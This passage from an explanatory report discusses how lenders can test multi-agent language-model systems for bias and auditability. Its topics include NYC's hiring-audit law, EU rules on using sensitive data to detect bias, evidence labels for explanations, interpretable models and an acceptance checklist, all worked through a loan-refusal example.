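The combined effect was larger than the sum for two models and smaller for three, but only Gemini 3's excess is large compared with the margins of error. The statistical model helped more consistently. When only the predicting agent was biased, the average effect was 74% smaller than in a system with neither the statistical model nor the judge. With Gemini 3, that protection weakened when the judge and the explaining agent were also biased. A lender could use a conventional credit score in the same way, provided it has tested the score for bias.

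Morla and colleagues found that bias did not generally increase when they asked models to reason first, imagine a panel discussion or request more information. But each method used a single model call, so the result is weak evidence about agents that exchange messages. Together, the studies don't support a general rule that chains increase or reduce bias.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforceable since July 2023, was the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). It applies to employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion. They must post a summary of the latest audit on their websites and notify candidates in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool.

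The audits report adverse impact ratios for a tool. These ratios compare outcomes, so they don't show whether the tool would treat two identical candidates differently. The audits also don't measure the whole hiring process, whose ratio could be below four-fifths even if the tool's ratio is above it.

Enforcement has been weak. *Null Compliance* found that the law left employers much discretion and was of limited benefit to ordinary job seekers. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's first two years of enforcement. It concluded that the system was "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The city had received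 only two complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post.

Rejected candidates would be expected to file few complaints, since each sees only her own result and has no paired file to compare it with. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has promised to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations. Lawsuits may put more pressure on vendors. Gao and colleagues note that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

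### Using sensitive data to look for bias in the EU

Paired tests can use invented names, but comparing real applicants' outcomes requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to. The GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of data, including ethnicity, religion and health. Sex and age are not among them, so a lender can compare approvals by sex or age under the ordinary rules, but it needs a specific legal basis to compare them by ethnicity.

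The AI Act's new Article 4a, added by the Digital Omnibus, already provides one. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, explains that providers of high-risk systems may exceptionally process special categories of data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The conditions include:

- Other data, such as synthetic or anonymized data, would not achieve the purpose.
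- Technical limits prevent the provider from reusing the data for something else.
- The provider protects the data with state-of-the-art security.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias.

The article extends the option of using sensitive data to detect bias to deployers and to AI systems that aren't high-risk. A lender that only uses a vendor's agents could therefore rely on it too. In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies listed this use of sensitive data among their main concerns about the proposal, according to Mondaq.

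Because of the first condition, a regulator could reasonably ask why the lender collected applicants' ethnicity before trying paired files with invented names. The lender has a good answer if it suspects an error like agent A's missed payments, which a name swap can't reveal. It should write down that reason before collecting the data.

Having to delete the sensitive data could also leave the lender unable to prove later that it ran the test properly. The lender can keep the test design, the model versions and the totals for each group, provided the groups are large enough that nobody could identify an applicant from the totals. If it later changes a model or a prompt, it will have to repeat the comparison and may need to collect the sensitive data again.

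## Writing the explanation, and what to do when a question cannot be answered

The applicant, the officer who signs and the auditor need different statements, but the lender can write all three from the same evidence. In its own copy, it should mark each sentence with one of three labels:

- **Recorded:** the sentence repeats something in the stored record.
- **Tested:** somebody changed an input or a step, reran the system and measured the result.
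- **Inferred:** a person or a model worked it out from other evidence, by anything from simple arithmetic to a guess.

If the recorded figure is wrong, "We recorded your income as 2,300" is still accurate, but "Your income is 2,300" is false.

### Three statements about one refusal

Suppose nobody has found the misreading yet, but the lender has tested agent C at a series of incomes. The three statements might contain these sentences:

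| Reader | Sentence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | We refused your application because your debt payments were too high for the income we recorded. | Tested |
| Applicant | We recorded your income as 2,300 a month and your debt payments as 1,100. | Recorded |
| Applicant | With an income of 2,750 or more, your debts would have been within our limit. | Inferred by arithmetic |
| Officer | Agent C recommends refusal because the debt ratio is 47.8% and the limit is 40%. | Tested |
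| Officer | Agent A counted two payments as income, 1,500 and 800. | Recorded |
| Officer | No other payment in the statements counts as income. | Inferred, unchecked |
| Auditor | The officer approved the memo without opening the statements. | Recorded |
| Auditor | Agent C's recommendation changes at an income of about 2,750. | Tested |
| Auditor | The run broke the rule that a second source must confirm the income. | Inferred from the entry "second source: none" |

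The only false sentence is "No other payment in the statements counts as income." Every total depends on the assumption that nothing is missing, so ordinary software can add this sentence to every officer's note even if Agent A hasn't noticed the missing 900. The word "unchecked" in the note gives the officer a reason to open the statements. The auditor can also report the broken rule before anyone knows that the income is wrong.

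Once someone finds the misreading, the statements change:

| Reader | Sentence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Our calculation left out a monthly payment of 900. | Recorded |
| Applicant | Your income is 3,200 a month, so your debts are within our limit. | Inferred by arithmetic |
| Applicant | We have withdrawn the refusal, and an officer will decide your application again. | Recorded |
| Officer | The statements list three regular payments: 1,500, 800 and 900. | Recorded |
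| Officer | At an income of 3,200, agent C recommended refusal in 1 of 20 runs. | Tested |
| Officer | The debt ratio is 34.4%. | Inferred by arithmetic |
| Auditor | Correcting agent A's total raised approvals from 2 in 20 to 19 in 20. | Tested |
| Auditor | The omission very probably caused the refusal. | Inferred from the test |
| Auditor | Agent A may have left out payments in other files. | Inferred, not yet tested |

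The lender still doesn't know why agent A left out the payment. The auditor should say so in the statement instead of suggesting a plausible cause, such as a poor scan. Because other files may also be wrong, the lender has to recheck past refusals of applicants with several sources of income.

A language model can draft these sentences, but it shouldn't choose the labels on its own. A sentence labelled "recorded" needs a link to the log entry, one labelled "tested" needs the number of runs and the model version, and one labelled "inferred" needs the name of whoever drew the conclusion. If the lender can't supply what a sentence needs, it should delete the sentence or replace it with "We do not know."

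### The explanation packet and the auditability card

Researchers have proposed two standard formats for this kind of information. The Minimal Explanation Packet, from Chaduvula and colleagues, contains the explanation, the evidence and context behind it, and signs of how reliable it is. For a model that sorts job advertisements, the packet might contain SHAP scores, the text of the advertisement with the predicted category, and a measure of how stable the scores are when the text changes slightly. For an agent that books flights, it would contain the trace, the user's request with every tool call and result, and checks such as rubric flags and replays.

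The Auditability Card, from Nian and colleagues, has six questions for the developer of an agent system. Five cover their dimensions of auditability, and the sixth is about what happens when logs are missing. On the card they filled in for Aegis, their program for checking tool calls, they disclose that Aegis has no built-in way to recover missing logs.

| | Explanation packet | Auditability card |
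|---|---|---|
| Subject | One decision, or one model's general behavior | A whole system |
| Actions and context | The actual steps, inputs and results | Which actions and phases the system records |
| Compliance | Rubric flags for this run | Which rules an auditor can check from the record |
| Responsibility | No separate field | How much of the chain the record shows |
| Protection against changes | No field | The level of protection |
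| Reliability of the explanation | Stability tests, rubric flags or replays | No field |
| Missing logs | No field | What the system can still recover |
| Differences between groups | No field | No field |

A lender could ask for the card before buying a system, then prepare a packet for each disputed decision. If the card shows that the system doesn't store tool results, the lender knows in advance that its packets won't contain the text agent A read. The lender would have to add its bias test results to either format.

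The checks in a packet also need testing. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) damaged explanations by known amounts to test whether common quality measures detected the damage. Some measures scored the damaged explanation higher than the intact one. Neither format has much evidence to support it yet. Chaduvula and colleagues used the packet to organize their own analysis, and Nian and colleagues haven't carried out a complete audit of a working system.

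### Narrowing the task or letting fixed rules decide

Some questions will have no adequate answer. For example, a lender can't test whether an applicant's address affected a refusal if the vendor has retired the model. The lender then has to change how it makes the decision.

One option is to give the agent a narrower task. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a prototype at Erste Bank that compares corporate loan applications with the bank's lending policies and lists exceptions, missing information and possible violations. An officer can check each item on such a list against the documents, which is easier than judging one recommendation that combines all the items.

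Another option is to let the language model extract facts while fixed rules decide. *Natural-Language Policies to Executable Decisions* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at a Chinese tourism company. The model turns pricing policies into trees of conditions, which staff review. For each order, the model extracts the details and picks a path through a tree, and ordinary code calculates the price. Staff can correct the path, the tree or the extracted details. The system handled 3,960 orders in six months and cut the time per order from about ten minutes to under two.

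None of the 2,598 prices in the accuracy test had an invalid unit, a wrong total or a source outside the approved rules, largely because the model is designed never to write a price. But only 85.2% of the unit prices were correct, mainly because the model sometimes picked the wrong path. The test also left out the 47.9% of orders in which staff had corrected the list of items, often because customers had changed their plans.

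In the loan case, fixed rules would replace agent C but would still use the wrong income figure from agent A, so the lender would need a way to stop the process when the facts are incomplete.

*A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (Hölter, Geis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking medical bills that includes such a stop. Fixed rules check codes and quantities, while a language model judges whether the notes support each charge. The model must quote the notes when it finds that they support or contradict a charge. Besides "supported" and "not supported", the system can label a bill "insufficient documentation" or "not evaluable". The researchers compared this design with a single model doing everything, using 36 invented cases.

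| Model | Correct with rules and quotes | Correct with a single model | Bills wrongly accepted (rules and quotes / single model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma4:31b | 28 | 35 | 0 / 0 |
| medgemma:27b | 22 | 19 | 5 / 14 |
| qwen3:14b | 33 | 32 | 0 / 2 |
| qwen3:4b | 28 | 32 | 1 / 0 |

The design made two models more accurate and two less accurate. One reason for the drop is that the quotation rule blocked 21 judgements across two versions of the design, 19 of them correct. The rule checks only that the quoted words appear in the notes, so agent A's quotes of the payments of 1,500 and 800 would pass.

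A list of required details would help the lender more. When the researchers listed what the notes had to contain, all four models became better at noticing missing details. The lender could likewise require agent A to mark every incoming payment as counted or left out, and send the file to a person whenever it fails to mark one.

### Starting again with a person, or not using the system

If the problem affects only some files, a person can decide those again. They have to work from the statements and the policy, without the memo, so that it doesn't anchor their decision.

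If the lender can't answer the questions for most files and doesn't have enough staff to decide those files from scratch, it should not use the system. A vendor that returns only a memo, and refuses access to intermediate results and testing, would put the lender in this position.

### The case for interpretable models

An interpretable model is one that people can follow from input to output, such as a short list of rules or a points system. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that organizations should use such models for important decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards.

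Rudin's main argument is that a separate explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the original model in every case, the organization could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10%, and the person affected can't tell which cases those are. Even an explanation that predicts the outputs well may name factors the model never used.

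Complicated models also create more opportunities for error. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of them, the chance of at least one error on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. A three-rule model based on age, sex and past offenses was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from one Florida county. Rudin thinks the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is largely a myth for structured data with meaningful variables.

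Rudin proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Under a weaker proposal, organizations that introduce opaque models would have to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives.

The main objection to simple models is that they can be less accurate, and sometimes less fair. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) built credit scores from more than 500 variables. An unrestricted lender would approve non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. Restricting the lender to a simple model narrowed the gap by only 1.0 point and made predictions considerably worse. Allowing a complex model but regulating it with an explanation aimed at group differences reduced the gap to almost zero, and predictions remained good.

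Their simple model was a linear regression on a few variables, so the result doesn't rule out a better interpretable model. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* and found no consistent ranking for classification tasks, such as predicting default. A lender would have to try several of these methods before concluding that none is accurate enough.

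Restricting the design can also reduce coverage. In *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), a language model wrote readable rules once, as code, to predict which company founders would succeed. Of the founders the rules picked, 37.5% succeeded, compared with 30.0% of those picked by GPT-4o, which judged each founder separately. But the reported scores imply that the rules found only about 11% of the successful founders, while GPT-4o found about 16%.

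Rudin's argument is strongest for agent C. The lender's debt limit is already an interpretable rule, so using a language model to apply it adds risk for no benefit. The argument is weaker for agent A, which reads scanned pages instead of structured data. A practical solution there is to keep the language model but make its output easy to check. For anything more complicated than a debt limit, the lender should follow Rudin's weaker proposal and measure an interpretable alternative on its own applications.

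### Visible steps that may still be wrong

Combining a language model with fixed calculations produces steps that people can inspect, but those steps may be wrong. *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI* (Pehlke and Jansen, 2025) tests a system that follows an established method for analyzing complex problems. GPT-5 lists the factors that matter and scores how strongly each affects the others. Ordinary code then adds up the scores and gives each factor one of four roles, such as "active" for a factor that affects others strongly but is only weakly affected by them.

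In 100 runs on the same question about shipping clothes from Shanghai to the Nordic countries, the system found an average of 55.5% of the 26 factors in a Swedish study done by people, with a range from 23.1% to 80.8%. It gave the factors it found the same role as the study did about 57% of the time. These averages suggest that it matched both the factor and its role for roughly 31% of the study's factors.

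However, another version of GPT-5 gave the analyses an average quality score of 92.97 out of 100, and gave the human study 93. The grader scored completeness and coherence, and an analysis can have both without agreeing with the human study. The grader may also have given higher scores to text from a closely related model.

The human study isn't a perfect standard, because another group of experts might have chosen different factors. Eight of the 26 factors came from a later company workshop and were largely outside the question the system received. On the other 18, average agreement was 62.9%. But the wide range between runs is a problem whichever answer is right, because a user who ran the system once would see a complete table of scores and no sign that the next run might differ.

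The code can assign every role correctly from the scores it receives even if those scores are wrong, just as agent C divided correctly but used the wrong income. Inspectable steps are useful because a reviewer can check each one against outside evidence, but someone still has to carry out those checks.

### An acceptance checklist

Before using a system like the one in the loan case, a lender should set a pass condition for each question. The numbers here are examples, and each lender should choose its own before seeing any results.

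| Question | Pass condition | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| What drove the output? | Changing the stated reason changes the recommendation rate by at least 80 percentage points, and changing an irrelevant detail has no measurable effect | Let fixed rules or an interpretable model decide |
| Can someone else check the reasoning? | Reviewers with the source documents and a normal workload catch at least 90% of planted errors | Narrow the task, or have people decide afresh |
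| Can a reviewer trace each step to source data? | In 60 random files, an outsider traces every figure to an original record and finds nothing missing from any total | Require the missing records, or do not use the system |
| Did bias enter? | Paired files and wrongful refusals both show differences between groups below a set limit, in tests large enough to detect a difference of that size | Find and correct the step responsible, or do not use the system |

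In the loan case, agent C would meet the first half of the first condition, because its refusal rate fell from 90% to 5% when the income changed. The applicant's file would fail the third condition because agent A's total leaves out 900. The lender would have to correct the total and run the remaining tests before it used the agents on another application.
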